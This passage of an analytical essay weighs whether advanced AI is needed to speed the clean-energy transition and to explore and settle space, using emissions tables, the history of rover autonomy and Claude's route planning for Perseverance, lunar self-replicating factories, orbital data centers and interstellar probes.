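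A defender could reply that an emissions scenario is not a real alternative if no government follows it. Similarly, Resources for the Future's *Global Energy Outlook 2026* (2026) excludes 1.5°C scenarios because they now offer little practical guidance, although it accepts that overshooting 1.5°C and returning to it is technically possible. The objection is reasonable, but whether it supports the case for AI depends on why governments don't follow the scenario.

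### Whether intelligence would remove the obstacles

The ETC describes the energy transition as "a speed and delivery challenge, not a technology challenge". More intelligence would help much more with some of the obstacles than with others.

*Grids and permits.* IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) lists grid connections, new transmission lines, transformers and gas turbines among the bottlenecks that delay data centers for years. Wind and solar farms need most of the same things. As with nuclear plants, AI could speed up the paperwork, but local residents would still have to agree. For now, the AI boom is making the delays worse because data centers are joining the same queues.

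Stern and colleagues report that Africa has about 60% of the world's best sites for solar power but received less than 2% of clean energy investment in 2023. Most of the cost of a solar plant comes at the start, so interest rates matter a great deal. Annual payments on a 25-year loan are twice as high at 12% interest as at 4%. Stern and colleagues suggest that AI could lower rates by assessing risks better where information is scarce. That would help where lenders overestimate the risk, but not where an unstable currency justifies the high rate.

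Most new power infrastructure in many regions is already clean, but existing coal plants in Asia could run for decades. Their owners have already paid for them, so new solar power has to cost less than a plant's coal alone to make closing the plant worthwhile. Clean energy could become cheap enough to do that, and advanced AI might make this happen sooner. Governments could also make closure worthwhile with a carbon price or by paying owners to close their plants.

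The UN climate talks in Antalya in November 2026 failed to adopt a goal of meeting 35% of energy demand with electricity by 2035, and the ETC blames federal policy for keeping the transition from accelerating in the United States. AI could help voters and officials understand their options, but it could also help people who want to mislead them. Better analysis also doesn't settle who should pay, which is what many of these political disputes are about.

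The United States has far more AI computing power than China, but China installs as much renewable capacity as the rest of the world combined. This suggests that industrial policy has mattered more than AI for clean energy so far, and that a lack of intelligence may not be the main obstacle. The comparison is crude, because AI is new and China began its solar industry long ago.

### If action waits for AI

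Schmidt said he would rather bet on AI solving the climate problem than constrain AI. Data centers' direct emissions would cause little warming. If they rise from about 200 million tonnes a year to 350 million by 2035, they will total under 3 billion tonnes over ten years. The IPCC's best estimate is that each 1,000 billion tonnes of CO2 warms the planet by about 0.45°C, so all of the world's data centers would add about a thousandth of a degree. The indirect damage could be greater. According to Joshi, American utilities cite demand from data centers as a reason for missing climate targets and keeping coal plants open.

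Relying on AI to speed up the transition becomes risky if people treat it as a reason to put off other action. Indicators of Global Climate Change (IGCC) found that human-caused warming reached 1.37°C in 2025. The table shows the resulting warming from CO2 if emissions stay at 43 billion tonnes a year until a transition begins, then fall in a straight line to zero over 30 years, or over 15 if AI doubles the speed.

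| Path | CO2 still to come (billion tonnes) | Warming reached |
|---|---|---|
| Start now, without advanced AI | 650 | 1.66°C |
| Start now, with AI doubling the speed after 10 years | 500 | 1.60°C |
| Wait 10 years for AI, which doubles the speed | 750 | 1.71°C |
| Wait 20 years for AI, which doubles the speed | 1,180 | 1.90°C |
| Wait 10 years for AI, which doesn't help | 1,080 | 1.85°C |

Waiting ten years for an AI that halves the length of a 30-year transition leads to slightly higher cumulative emissions than starting now without it. To break even, AI would have to cut the transition to ten years after a ten-year wait, or complete it instantly after a fifteen-year wait. The best path is to start now and use AI when it arrives, which doesn't require predicting when that will be.

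The table probably understates the harm from waiting. It leaves out methane and other gases, and human-caused warming is rising by about 0.27°C a decade, faster than CO2 alone would explain. It also assumes that a later transition would be no harder, but building fewer solar panels and batteries in the meantime would make the transition more expensive at the start.

Very capable AI that arrived late could still help remove CO2 from the air, but physics limits how much it could help. Reducing global warming from 1.7°C to 1.5°C through CO2 removal alone would require removing about 440 billion tonnes, or ten years of current emissions. Separating a tonne of CO2 from air takes at least about 125 kilowatt-hours, whatever the technology. Even at that minimum, removing 440 billion tonnes would use nearly two years of the world's current electricity output, and real machines need many times more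 energy.

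## What autonomy has added to space missions

The history of spaceflight gives some indication of what people could do in space without advanced AI. Since 1957 they have flown to the Moon, landed robots on Mars and sent probes into interstellar space, with narrow AI or none at all. These missions also show which tasks required a machine to act by itself.

Engineers call a spacecraft autonomous if it acts without waiting for instructions. Autonomy doesn't have to involve AI, since even a thermostat is autonomous.

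### Signal delay

Spacecraft need some autonomy because radio signals, which travel at the speed of light, take time to reach them. The table gives the one-way travel time. Controllers wait twice as long to see the result of a command.

| Destination | One-way delay | What controllers on Earth can do |
|---|---|---|
| Moon | 1.3 seconds | Steer a slow vehicle by hand |
| Mars at its nearest | 3 minutes | Correct a plan, but not steer |
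| Mars at its farthest | 22 minutes | Send a plan and read the result later |
| Jupiter | 33–54 minutes | Send commands for a flyby well in advance |
| Neptune | 4 hours | The same, with one or two exchanges a working day |
| Voyager 1 | 24 hours | Ask a question and get the answer two days later |

The Moon is close enough for remote control. In 1973, Soviet drivers on Earth steered the Lunokhod 2 rover for 39 kilometers in less than five months, according to collectSPACE's *Perseverance Mars rover sets record for distance driven on another world* (2026). Remote control would be far too slow on Mars, where a signal takes 25 minutes to reach Earth and return at the planet's average distance. If a rover that drives 93 meters an hour had to stop every 10 meters and wait for instructions, it would cover only about 19 meters an hour, even if someone on Earth always replied instantly.

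Landing on Mars requires autonomy, however quickly controllers respond. The descent takes about seven minutes, and when NASA, the US space agency, landed its Perseverance rover in February 2021, signals took eleven minutes to reach Earth. By the time controllers learned that the descent had begun, the rover was already on the ground. But two Viking landers managed the descent in 1976 with radar and simple onboard programs, so a task can need autonomy without needing AI.

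### Goals instead of commands

Controllers traditionally send a spacecraft a timed list of commands. In May 1999 NASA tried sending goals instead to Deep Space 1, a probe for testing new technology that was then nearly 100 million kilometers away. A program called Remote Agent had to work out how to meet those goals. One part made a schedule, another carried it out, and a third compared sensor readings with a model of the spacecraft to find out what had broken. When engineers simulated a thruster that wouldn't fire, Remote Agent switched to a way of steering that didn't use it.

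The first run ended early because two parts of the program were each waiting for the other, a fault that ground tests had missed. A second run met the remaining goals. The experiment lasted only a few days, though, and most later probes have continued to use command lists.

AEGIS, a program that picks targets for scientific instruments, has been used much more. The Curiosity rover, which landed on Mars in 2012, carries a laser that vaporizes specks of rock to identify the elements in them. Without AEGIS, the rover has to wait at each new location until scientists have seen its pictures and chosen a rock. AEGIS finds rocks in the pictures itself, ranks them by properties the scientists have specified, and aims the laser. Raymond Francis and colleagues reported in 2017 that it chose the type of material scientists most wanted over 93% of the time, compared with about 24% expected without intelligent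 targeting. The rover could therefore take useful measurements during hours it would otherwise have spent waiting.

### How much Perseverance drives itself

NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) runs the Perseverance rover, which uses a self-driving system called AutoNav. AutoNav looks up to 15 meters ahead, compares possible routes, checks the ground under each wheel and avoids areas that operators have marked as forbidden (JPL, *NASA’s Perseverance Mars Rover Ready to Roll for Miles in Years Ahead*, 2025). Earlier rovers had simpler versions. Sojourner, in 1997, had to stop every 13 centimeters to assess the ground, and Spirit and Opportunity, which landed in 2004, had to stop every half meter. Perseverance can keep moving while it plans because it has a second computer for processing images.

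JPL usually says that more than 90% of Perseverance's driving has been autonomous. But *Roving on the Edge* (Maimone, Verma and colleagues, 2026) shows that the rover's AutoNav software was free to steer around obstacles for 75% of the distance driven up to December 2025. For another 23%, the rover followed a path sent from Earth. The higher figure probably includes stretches where the software examined the terrain without steering. *Autonomous robotics is driving Perseverance rover's progress on Mars* (Verma, Maimone and colleagues, 2023) used a broad measure of this kind, reporting that AutoNav had "evaluated" 88% of the first 17.7 kilometers. Even 75% is far above the 6% for Curiosity given in IEEE Spectrum's *Perseverance Smashes Autonomous Driving Record on Mars* (2026), or Opportunity's 5%.

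Perseverance averages 93 meters an hour when AutoNav is steering. Curiosity's speed with an earlier version was about 20 meters an hour, according to NASA. Better software isn't the only reason for the difference. Sharp rocks had punctured Curiosity's wheels, and its AutoNav couldn't avoid such rocks, so its drivers had a good reason not to use it. Perseverance has tougher wheels, and its mission plan allows long drives between sampling sites.

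Perseverance's 2023 crossing of a dense boulder field is a fairer comparison. It took six days of autonomous driving, and a JPL engineer estimated that Curiosity would have taken about 12 days longer (JPL's *Autonomous Systems Help NASA’s Perseverance Do More Science on Mars* (2023)). That makes Perseverance about three times as fast on difficult ground, though the figure for Curiosity is a guess by someone who had worked on AutoNav for seven years.

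On October 11, 2026, Perseverance passed Opportunity's record for distance driven on another world. It had covered 45.22 kilometers in five and a half years, while Opportunity took almost 15 years to go nearly as far.

AutoNav was also unusable for two months in 2024 because the slopes were steeper than its limit of 16 degrees or the rocks were too dense. Engineers on Earth studied the problem and relaxed some of the limits. Later that year, a 75-meter stretch of ground was so featureless that the rover often couldn't use its cameras to measure how far it had moved. That stretch accounts for 42% of all such failures in the mission.

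Until this year, the main limit on the Perseverance rover's long drives on Mars was that it gradually lost track of its position, by up to 35 meters. It then had to stop and wait a day or more for experts on Earth to locate it. JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Now Autonomously Pinpoints Its Location on Mars* (2026) describes a program, first used in regular operations in February, that matches the rover's pictures to a map from orbit and finds its position to within 25 centimeters in about two minutes.

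Even so, faster driving alone would add little more. The rover drove for about 467 hours in 1,710 Martian days, or roughly 1% of its time on Mars, based on figures from Maimone and colleagues. The rest went on nights, recharging, drilling, measurements and waiting for instructions. More capable AI could shorten the waiting and perhaps choose better measurements, but the rover would still need to recharge.

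### A route planned by a general model

AutoNav, AEGIS and the positioning program are all narrow systems. In December 2025 JPL tried a general model, Anthropic's Claude, on route planning, which humans normally do. AutoNav steers around nearby rocks but can't see far enough to choose the overall route, so planners study images and mark a trail of waypoints, usually no more than 100 meters apart.

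Claude planned a route for the Perseverance rover using orbital images, slope data and guidance based on JPL's years of experience. It identified bedrock, boulder fields and sand ripples, built the route from ten-meter segments, then critiqued and revised it. It also wrote the commands in the rover's specialized programming language. Engineers ran the commands through a simulated copy of the rover and checked more than 500,000 variables before sending them to Mars. Perseverance drove 210 meters on December 8 and 246 meters on December 10, according to JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026).

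Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* reports that engineers made only minor changes to Claude's plans. For example, ground-level images that Claude had not seen showed sand ripples beside a narrow corridor more clearly, so the drivers split that part of the route into shorter segments. The trial was sensible, but two drives that engineers had checked beforehand can't show how often Claude would make a dangerous mistake, such as steering a rover into soft sand, where Spirit got permanently stuck in 2009.

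Claude ran on Earth, so it did nothing about the signal delay, but it could save labor. According to Anthropic, the engineers estimate that it could halve the time they spend planning routes. That would help because budget cuts and departures have shrunk the team. Halving the planning time wouldn't double the number of drives, since the rover generally receives new instructions no more than once a day.

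Running such a model on Mars would be much harder. Perseverance's main computers use a design from 1997 because they have to survive radiation. The positioning program runs on a faster phone processor from the mid-2010s, which the rover originally used to communicate with a small helicopter. Engineers have had to work around damaged bits in that processor's memory. Space hardware will improve, but for now a capable general model has to stay near a data center.

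### What people did with little or no AI

Twelve astronauts walked on the Moon between 1969 and 1972. The computer that guided their landings had about four kilobytes of working memory and followed fixed equations, and the pilots took over much of the steering near the ground. On the last mission, Eugene Cernan and Harrison Schmitt drove 35.7 kilometers over three days, with about four and a half hours at the controls. The Mars rover Perseverance covered 412 meters on its best day, which also took about four and a half hours.

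The comparison is unfair because the rover has much less power and cost far less than sending people. Its top speed is also about 150 meters an hour, so a superintelligent driver could have covered at most about 660 meters in that time. To go much farther, engineers would have to build a different vehicle.

NASA's two Voyager probes, launched in 1977, explored the outer planets with computers that hold about 70 kilobytes of memory each. The probes can switch to backup equipment when something fails, but people on Earth do nearly all of the thinking. In November 2023 a memory chip on Voyager 1 failed, and the probe began sending unreadable data. Engineers moved the affected software to undamaged parts of the memory and had readable data again on April 20, 2024, as Space Daily's *In late 2023, Voyager 1 began sending unreadable data from interstellar space* (2026) reports.

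Each exchange with the probe took 45 hours, which left time for about 80 exchanges in those five months, so the delay was probably not the main bottleneck. Engineers had to understand decades-old software, and a very capable AI on Earth might well have found the fault sooner. It may soon be possible to test this, because Voyager 1 stopped sending data again on November 14, 2026. Four days later, *1 light-day from Earth! NASA's Voyager 1 probe hits huge milestone* (Gohd, 2026) reported that the probe was a full light-day away. *Voyager 1 Communication Fails Right as It Hits a Full Light-Day* (Tangermann, 2026) reported that NASA was still looking into why the data had stopped on November 27.

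Reusable rockets have made spaceflight much cheaper, and they land with conventional mathematics. At every moment, the guidance program has to choose a thrust *T* that brings the rocket to the pad at zero speed with as little fuel as possible. The engine can't run below a minimum thrust *ρ*₁ or above a maximum *ρ*₂, so

*ρ*₁ ≤ |*T*| ≤ *ρ*₂

The minimum makes the problem hard. It leaves a hole in the middle of the range of allowed thrusts, and a program searching for the best path can get stuck on one that is only better than its neighbors. In 2007 Behçet Açıkmeşe and Scott Ploen, then at JPL, replaced this condition with an easier pair by adding a variable Γ:

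|*T*| ≤ Γ and *ρ*₁ ≤ Γ ≤ *ρ*₂

The program now minimizes the total of Γ over the flight. The new conditions permit thrusts that the engine can't produce, but Açıkmeşe and Ploen proved that the best solution never uses them, so it also solves the original problem. A computer can find this solution in a fraction of a second. Lars Blackmore, who led SpaceX's work on landing, wrote in 2016 that the company's rockets use onboard optimization of this general kind. The rocket acts by itself in the final minutes, but the method doesn't learn from data.

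### Crews that can't wait for an answer

Crews have lived on the International Space Station continuously since November 2000. They have never had to manage alone, because controllers watch the station's systems around the clock and can talk to the crew almost without delay. On a round trip to Mars, which would take about three years, an answer from Earth could take 44 minutes. The Sun would also block most communication for about two weeks every couple of years, unless a satellite relayed signals around it.

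| Task | Help for a station crew | On a flight to Mars |
|---|---|---|
| Medical care | Live advice, and a return to Earth within days | Late advice and no early return |
| Repair | Live diagnosis, and parts on the next cargo ship | Crew diagnose urgent faults and use the parts they have |
| Planning | Controllers write and revise the schedule | Crew revise it themselves when something goes wrong |

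Some problems can wait for an answer from Earth. In 2020, doctors described the case of a space station astronaut who had developed a blood clot in a neck vein. Specialists on Earth chose the treatment, radiologists guided the astronaut's ultrasound scans in real time, and a cargo ship brought a more convenient drug about six weeks later. Only the guided scans required a short signal delay. The choice of treatment could have waited 44 minutes, and an AI could not have supplied the drug that the cargo ship brought.

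Repairs also vary in how long they can wait for help from Earth. After an oxygen tank exploded on Apollo 13 in 1970, controllers had about two hours to help the crew move into the lunar module before the main cabin lost power. A crew near Mars would have to make that move without help from controllers. The Apollo 13 crew improvised an air filter more than a day later, and the instructions for it could have arrived in time even with a Mars radio delay.

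NASA's Human Research Program lists as an official risk that a crew with less live support may miss a dangerous mistake in a procedure or fail to respond to an unexpected critical fault. Its researchers want onboard systems that monitor equipment, diagnose faults, guide the crew through repairs and help with medical decisions. They have tested some of these functions on the station. In one trial in the mid-2010s, software interpreted readings from a water-quality analyzer for the crew, a job that controllers normally do. In another, astronauts planned their own schedules with a program that warned them when activities conflicted.

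General models are starting to contribute. In 2025 NASA and Google described a medical assistant for crews without a doctor at hand. Three physicians judged its diagnosis and treatment likely to be correct 88% of the time for an ankle injury, 80% for ear pain and 74% for pain in the side. Those figures are promising for ordinary complaints but too low for a crew to rely on in an emergency, though newer models may do considerably better.

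A system that could replace all of mission control in any unforeseen crisis would come close to AGI. NASA could reduce the need for such a system by sending a doctor and an engineer, carrying more spare parts, and building simpler equipment that the crew can take apart. Each of these adds weight or cost, so advanced AI might make a Mars flight cheaper and safer. No one knows whether a crew could reach Mars and return at an acceptable risk without it, because nobody has tried.

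People have even less experience of settlement. The longest stay on the Moon lasted three days, and the longest single spaceflight about 14 months. Every crew has lived on supplies from Earth and expected to go home. A settlement would have to make most of what it used, and no mission has tested how much machine intelligence that would take.

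## What settling space would require of machine intelligence

Evidence about what a settlement beyond Earth would need comes from engineering studies and experiments on parts of the problem. How much AI a settlement would need depends on what people want to build. A small town on the Moon would need far less than a colony around another star.

### Air, food and cargo

The biologist Kelly Weinersmith and the cartoonist Zach Weinersmith set out to write a hopeful guide to space settlement but became skeptics. In *A City on Mars* (2023), they argue that advocates have thought hard about rockets but neglected biology, ecology and law. They would rather send a large group after decades of research than a small one soon.

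Doubts about life support are well founded. In 1991 eight people sealed themselves into Biosphere 2, a 1.3-hectare complex of greenhouses in Arizona, for two years. They grew most of their food but were often hungry, and after 16 months the oxygen in the air had fallen from 21% to about 14%, so the operators had to pump more in. Microbes in the rich soil were using up the oxygen, and the concrete walls were absorbing carbon dioxide that the plants could have turned back into oxygen. Advanced AI might design a better balance of soil and plants, but testing the design could still take years, because a gas that builds up slightly each month can take that long to become a problem. People are also making progress without advanced AI. Volunteers in Beijing later spent 370 days in a sealed laboratory that recycled about 98% of its materials.

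Radiation is a simpler problem. The Curiosity rover measured about 0.67 millisieverts a day on the surface of Mars, and NASA limits its astronauts to 600 millisieverts over a career, so an unprotected resident would reach the limit in two and a half years. A few meters of soil on the roof would stop most of the radiation, and the machines needed to dig it would not require much intelligence.

Shipping cargo to Mars is expensive. At 1.8 kilograms of packaged food per person per day, 1,000 people would eat about 660 tonnes a year, or roughly seven shiploads if each ship landed 100 tonnes. Musk has estimated that a city able to survive without Earth would need about a million tonnes of cargo. In 2024 he put the cost of landing a tonne on Mars at about $1 billion and said it had to fall to $100,000. A million tonnes would cost $1 quadrillion at the higher price, about nine times the world's annual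 output, and $100 billion at the lower one. Advanced AI could help by designing cheaper rockets, and robots could reduce the cargo needed by building with local materials.

NASA and SpaceX both plan to send robots first. *Elon Musk wants to build AI satellite factories on the moon* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes NASA's plan to explore the Moon's south pole with robots, install power, cargo and communications systems between 2029 and 2032, and then make the outpost livable. Eight companies will compete for up to $10 billion of deliveries. *Elon Musk's plans to colonize space launches this year* (Zimmerman, 2026) reports that Musk now wants a city on the Moon within ten years and the first cargo for Mars within seven. Jim Cantrell, an early member of SpaceX, told Zimmerman that "the robots build the settlement before the humans show up".

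Operators on Earth could control such robots on the Moon but not on Mars, where robots working before anyone arrived would have to deal with surprises themselves. Advanced AI may well be necessary to finish a Martian town before its residents land. If a small crew can go first and direct the robots from nearby, advanced AI is helpful but not necessary.

Robert Zubrin, the engineer who founded the Mars Society, is much more optimistic than the Weinersmiths. In *The New World on Mars* (2024), he expects a shortage of workers to push settlers to invent better robots and AI, which they could sell to Earth. On this view, AI is a product of settlement rather than a condition for it. Selling these inventions would answer the Weinersmiths' complaint that Mars has nothing worth exporting. But engineers on Earth have far more colleagues and laboratories, so it isn't clear why Martians would invent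 these things first.

### Trials that take a generation

A space settlement whose residents can't have children would need newcomers to maintain its population. Nobody knows whether people could have healthy children in the gravity of Mars, which is 38% of Earth's, or of the Moon, which is 17%. Japanese researchers reported in 2023 that mice kept at lunar gravity in a centrifuge on the space station maintained their muscle mass, though their muscle fibers still changed type. Mouse embryos have developed on the station for four days. As far as is publicly known, no mammal has gone from conception to birth in space.

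A cautious program might follow several generations of mice for two years, then two generations of monkeys for ten, and then the first children for twenty, until they are adults. Waiting for the animals and children to grow would take 32 years. If planning and analysis added eight years and AI did them instantly, the total would fall from 40 years to 32. Finding out whether those children could have healthy children of their own would take about two more decades.

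AI might shorten the program by predicting the results of some trials, so researchers could skip them. But to predict how low gravity affects pregnancy, it would need data that nobody has collected. Supporters of early settlement say that people learn to live in a place by living there, which is reasonable for running greenhouses but a poor argument for having babies on Mars before the animal trials.

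Engineers could also avoid the question by using a rotating wheel to simulate gravity. Its occupants would feel an outward acceleration of ω²*r*, where *r* is the wheel's radius and ω is its rotation rate in radians per second. To match Earth's gravity at one turn a minute, the radius has to be about 900 meters. Launching such a wheel from Earth would be too expensive, so its builders would need an industry in space.

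### O'Neill's ten thousand workers

The Princeton physicist Gerard O'Neill proposed such an industry in the 1970s. Miners would dig up lunar soil, and a mass driver, a long electromagnetic launcher, would throw it into space. Colonists in rotating habitats would use it to build more habitats, as well as satellites that beamed solar power to Earth. A NASA summer study in 1975 designed a wheel-shaped habitat for 10,000 people with about 10 million tonnes of shielding.

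O'Neill's plan relied on human workers, which suggests that space industry doesn't need AI in principle, but the price was a problem. Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues (2016), in *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization*, cite his estimate that a colony could pay for itself only with more than 10,000 people doing manufacturing work. They conclude that a colony needing so many workers stood little chance.

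### A factory that copies itself

In 1980 another NASA summer study proposed replacing most of the workers with a self-replicating machine, or a set of machines, that could build copies of itself from local materials. The mathematician John von Neumann had already shown that self-replication is logically possible. His machine follows a tape of instructions to build a copy of its body, then duplicates the tape and puts the duplicate in the copy, so the tape never has to contain a description of itself.

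*Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) describes a 100-tonne "seed" factory for the Moon. It includes 12 tonnes of robots that melt soil into paving, 4.4 tonnes of mining robots, chemical plants, workshops, and a 22-tonne roof of solar cells. The seed would take a year to unpack and then make its own weight in products each year, including another factory. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) gives the factory's width as 120 meters and its power needs as 1.7 megawatts.

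If every factory builds one copy and each copy does the same, the total mass after *n* doublings is

*M* = 100 tonnes × 2^*n*

Ten doublings multiply the mass by 1,024, and twenty multiply it by about a million. Freitas and Gilbreath allow one working year per doubling, which takes two calendar years, presumably because a solar-powered factory stops during the lunar night. Ten doublings would take 20 years, assuming the factories last. If half of them broke down permanently every working year, the total would never grow.

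Growth also depends on *closure*, the share of the factory's parts that it can make itself. Earlier studies had found that 90–96% was achievable. The rest, such as electronics and precision bearings, would come from Earth. Engineers call these "vitamin parts", and the table shows how many tonnes of them the next doubling would need.

| Doublings so far | Factory mass (tonnes) | Imports at 95% closure | Imports at 99.9% closure |
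|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 5 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 3,200 | 160 | 3 |
| 10 | 102,400 | 5,120 | 102 |
| 15 | 3.3 million | 164,000 | 3,300 |
| 20 | 105 million | 5.2 million | 105,000 |

At 95% closure, imports double along with everything else, so they start out trivial but eventually become impossible to supply. Full closure avoids this but requires processing much more soil. Freitas and Gilbreath compared three mixes of materials and found that processing 2 to 14 kilograms of lunar soil per kilogram of product gave over 90% closure. Full closure took 45 kilograms for a factory designed around common lunar elements, and almost 3,000 for the mix that American industry uses.

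The study didn't assume anything like AGI. The factory's complete description came to 272 billion bits, or 34 gigabytes, which fits on a phone. Freitas and Gilbreath preferred full autonomy, but they also considered remote control from Earth, human supervision of routine automation, and people living in the factory. On Earth, people and machines working together already reproduce all their own equipment. Doing this without people has proved much harder. The best-known attempt, the RepRap 3D printer of 2008, printed many of its own plastic parts, but people had to supply the motors and electronics and assemble it.

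### Starting with crude machines

Metzger and colleagues would land much less than 100 tonnes, starting with a 7.7-tonne shipment of excavators, chemical plants, a metal refinery, 3D printers and three humanoid robots. These make a second generation of equipment that is cruder and two and a half times as heavy, because the first lunar alloys would be poor. Later generations improve until the sixth can make everything, including computer chips.

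| Generation | How people and machines share the work | Robot ability | Electronics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Remote control, perhaps with a crew on site | Insect | All from Earth |
| 2 | Remote control | Lizard | Mostly from Earth |
| 3 | Remote control, with trials of autonomy | Lizard | 90% lunar |
| 4 | Closely supervised autonomy | Mouse | 95% lunar |
| 5 | Loosely supervised autonomy | Mouse | 99% lunar |
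| 6 | Nearly full autonomy | Monkey | All lunar |

The animal levels come from the roboticist Hans Moravec. A "lizard" robot recognizes objects, a "mouse" learns from success and failure, and a "monkey" keeps a mental model of the world. Metzger and colleagues say that mouse level is enough to complete the lunar stage, and they call for human-level ability only for work far from Earth. Moravec expected human level by 2050. AI can already reason abstractly, which belongs to the human level. The larger gap is now in physical skill, since nobody has shown a team of robots that can build and repair a whole factory.

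In the slower version of the plan, people land 12 tonnes in total over several generations and end up with 156 tonnes of equipment and 60 robots. In the faster version, they land 41 tonnes and end up with as much as 40,000 tonnes of equipment and 100,000 robots. The launches to low Earth orbit for the slower version would cost about $0.5 billion at 2012 prices. This is a small part of the real cost because it excludes the journey on to the Moon, technology development and the remote operators' wages. *Space Development and Space Science Together, an Historic Opportunity* (2016) estimates that a crewed outpost and the development of the industry's hardware would together take less than 30% of the space station partners' civil space budgets.

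The results depend on physical limits. The main cases assume printers that make about half a kilogram of parts an hour, but commercial ones managed only 0.10–0.15. At the commercial speed, each generation could take ten years instead of two. Cutting sunlight from 70% to 40% of the month reduces growth more than tenfold. Advanced AI could help engineers design faster printers, but they would still need testing in lunar dust.

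Advanced AI looks helpful but not necessary for industry on the Moon, because people on Earth can direct the machines by radio. Metzger and colleagues give two reasons for making the machines more autonomous. The number of remote operators would otherwise have to grow with the industry, and the asteroid belt is too far away for remote control. A rapidly growing industry much farther away than the Moon would need either very capable machines or a lot of people on site.

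### Data centers as customers

SpaceX hopes to pay for space industry by selling computing, as O'Neill hoped to do by selling solar power. On November 25, 2026, the US government authorized the company to launch up to a million satellites that would serve as data centers (AFP, *U.S. clears SpaceX to launch up to 1 million orbital data-center satellites*, 2026). The satellites, called Starmind, would be 70–75 meters long and orbit 500 to 1,002 kilometers up (Szondy, *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*, 2026). Nvidia has announced a computing platform for them (Wall, *The heart of Starmind*, 2026), and the first satellite is due in orbit by 2033 (Aviation Week, *FCC Greenlights SpaceX Plan For Orbital Data Centers*).

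A satellite in the right orbit gets almost constant sunlight and needs no land or grid connection, but it can lose heat only by radiating it. A radiator panel at 27°C sheds about 800 watts per square meter from its two faces combined, so a megawatt of chips needs roughly 1,200 square meters of radiator. This is less than the area of the solar panels, so cooling alone doesn't rule out computing in orbit.

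Launch costs may determine whether orbital data centers make economic sense. If the equipment weighs 10 kilograms per kilowatt, which is light for a spacecraft, a gigawatt of capacity weighs 10,000 tonnes. Launching it costs $15 billion at $1,500 a kilogram, or $2 billion at $200. On Earth, a gigawatt of electricity at $60 per megawatt-hour costs about $2.6 billion over five years, so the savings on electricity cover the launch only near the lower price. Google researchers reached roughly the same conclusion in 2025. Companies might pay more to avoid waiting years for a grid connection. CircleID's *FCC Authorizes SpaceX’s Million-Satellite Orbital Data Center Constellation* mentions doubts about feasibility and crowded orbits, and an expert quoted in CBS News' *Would filling space with orbital data centers ruin the night sky?* warns that the satellites would be visible "from everybody's backyard".

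SpaceX eventually wants to build such satellites on the Moon from lunar materials, with chips from Earth, and to launch them with a mass driver. Fuel is a small part of the cost of a launch today, but Patrick Suermann, a professor of construction science quoted in Kovac's *Elon Musk reveals SpaceX plans to build satellite factories on the moon*, calls it the most expensive part and thinks the plan could make economic sense for that reason. Launching from the Moon is physically easier because escaping it takes about a twentieth of the energy needed to escape Earth, and it has no air to slow a satellite leaving a mass driver. But the savings on launches would have to pay for a lunar factory, and SpaceX's space division lost $542 million in the company's first quarter as a public company.

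In this plan, AI matters more as a source of demand than as a source of labor. If enough people want to run models in orbit, they will pay for rockets and factories that settlers could also use. Computing satellites would not themselves house settlers, though, and the plan doesn't make advanced AI necessary, since demand for today's models might be enough.

### Probes to other galaxies

In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) ask whether a civilization could attempt the most ambitious kind of settlement, sending self-replicating probes to every galaxy within reach. They ask because, if it could, the absence of visible aliens is even more puzzling than it seems.

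Each probe carries a replicator of 30 grams, including its AI and manipulator arms. They chose this mass partly by comparison with an acorn, which can weigh a gram and still build an oak. Launchers near the Sun supply the speed, so the probe needs fuel only to slow down:

*v*/*c* = tanh(*w* ln(*m*₀/*m*₁))

Here *v* is the speed the spacecraft has to lose, *c* is the speed of light, *w* measures the engine's performance, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the masses before and after braking. For a fission engine, *w* is about 0.04. Stopping from half the speed of light with such an engine requires a mass before braking about a million times the mass after it, or some 31 tonnes to deliver 30 grams.

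| Braking engine | Launch mass | Speed | Probes launched | Time to power the launches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 35 tonnes | 50% of light speed | 231 million | 30 minutes |
| Fusion | 15 tonnes | 80% | 1.5 billion | 6 hours |
| Antimatter | 5 kilograms | 99% | 165 billion | 2.3 hours |

The last column assumes a swarm of solar collectors that surrounds the Sun and turns a third of its light into useful power. Armstrong and Sandberg would build it by taking Mercury apart. The work would start with one square kilometer of solar panels and take 31 years, with each batch of collectors powering the construction of more. The fastest probes need 40 launches per galaxy because a speck of dust could destroy a probe on the way.

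Nobody knows how to build the 30-gram replicator described in "Eternity in Six Hours". With a 500-tonne replicator, which the paper treats as an upper limit, the time needed to collect enough solar energy to launch the probes rises from six hours to 11,400 years. That is still brief compared with the age of a galaxy, so the paper's conclusion survives a very large error in the mass. The conclusion depends much more on the assumption that people will eventually automate every task they can perform. The paper predicts some form of AI within a few thousand years, so it can't show that interstellar settlement needs AI.

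Interstellar distances are a better argument for needing advanced AI. The nearest star to the Sun is 4.2 light-years away, so a request for help sent from there to Earth would take more than eight years to get an answer. Narrow AI could be enough for a probe that only flies past and sends back pictures. A probe that has to find ore on an unknown world, build an industry and repair whatever breaks would need much broader abilities. An acorn grows without intelligence, but evolution has fitted it to Earth's soil and air, and the probe would have no such fit to its destination. Advanced AI is therefore close to a requirement for settling other star systems, unless people are on board.

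### Crews, embryos and uploaded minds

A generation ship would in principle need no advanced AI, because its crew could make the decisions. At 1% of the speed of light the nearest star is about 420 years away, so the people who arrived would be distant descendants of those who left. In 2018 the astrophysicist Frédéric Marin and the physicist Camille Beluffi calculated that a crew of 98 could avoid inbreeding on a 6,300-year voyage, while the anthropologist Cameron Smith had earlier recommended at least 14,000 people. Accelerating a 10,000-tonne ship to 1% of light speed would take about 4.5 × 10¹⁹ joules, or 7% of the energy the world uses in a year, not counting losses or the fuel to stop. The ship's life support would also have to work for centuries, and the sealed habitat Biosphere 2 ran into trouble within two years.

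A ship carrying frozen embryos would be far lighter, but machines would have to raise the first children, which is one of the hardest jobs anyone could give them.

Some people hope to travel through space as software copied from their brains. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that a gram of diamond could in theory store as many minds as Britain has people. In 2024 researchers published a complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons, compared with 86 billion in a human brain. A working copy of a skilled person's mind would match that person at cognitive work, so uploading would be a way of building AGI rather than an alternative to it.

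### Machine settlers and the case for staying

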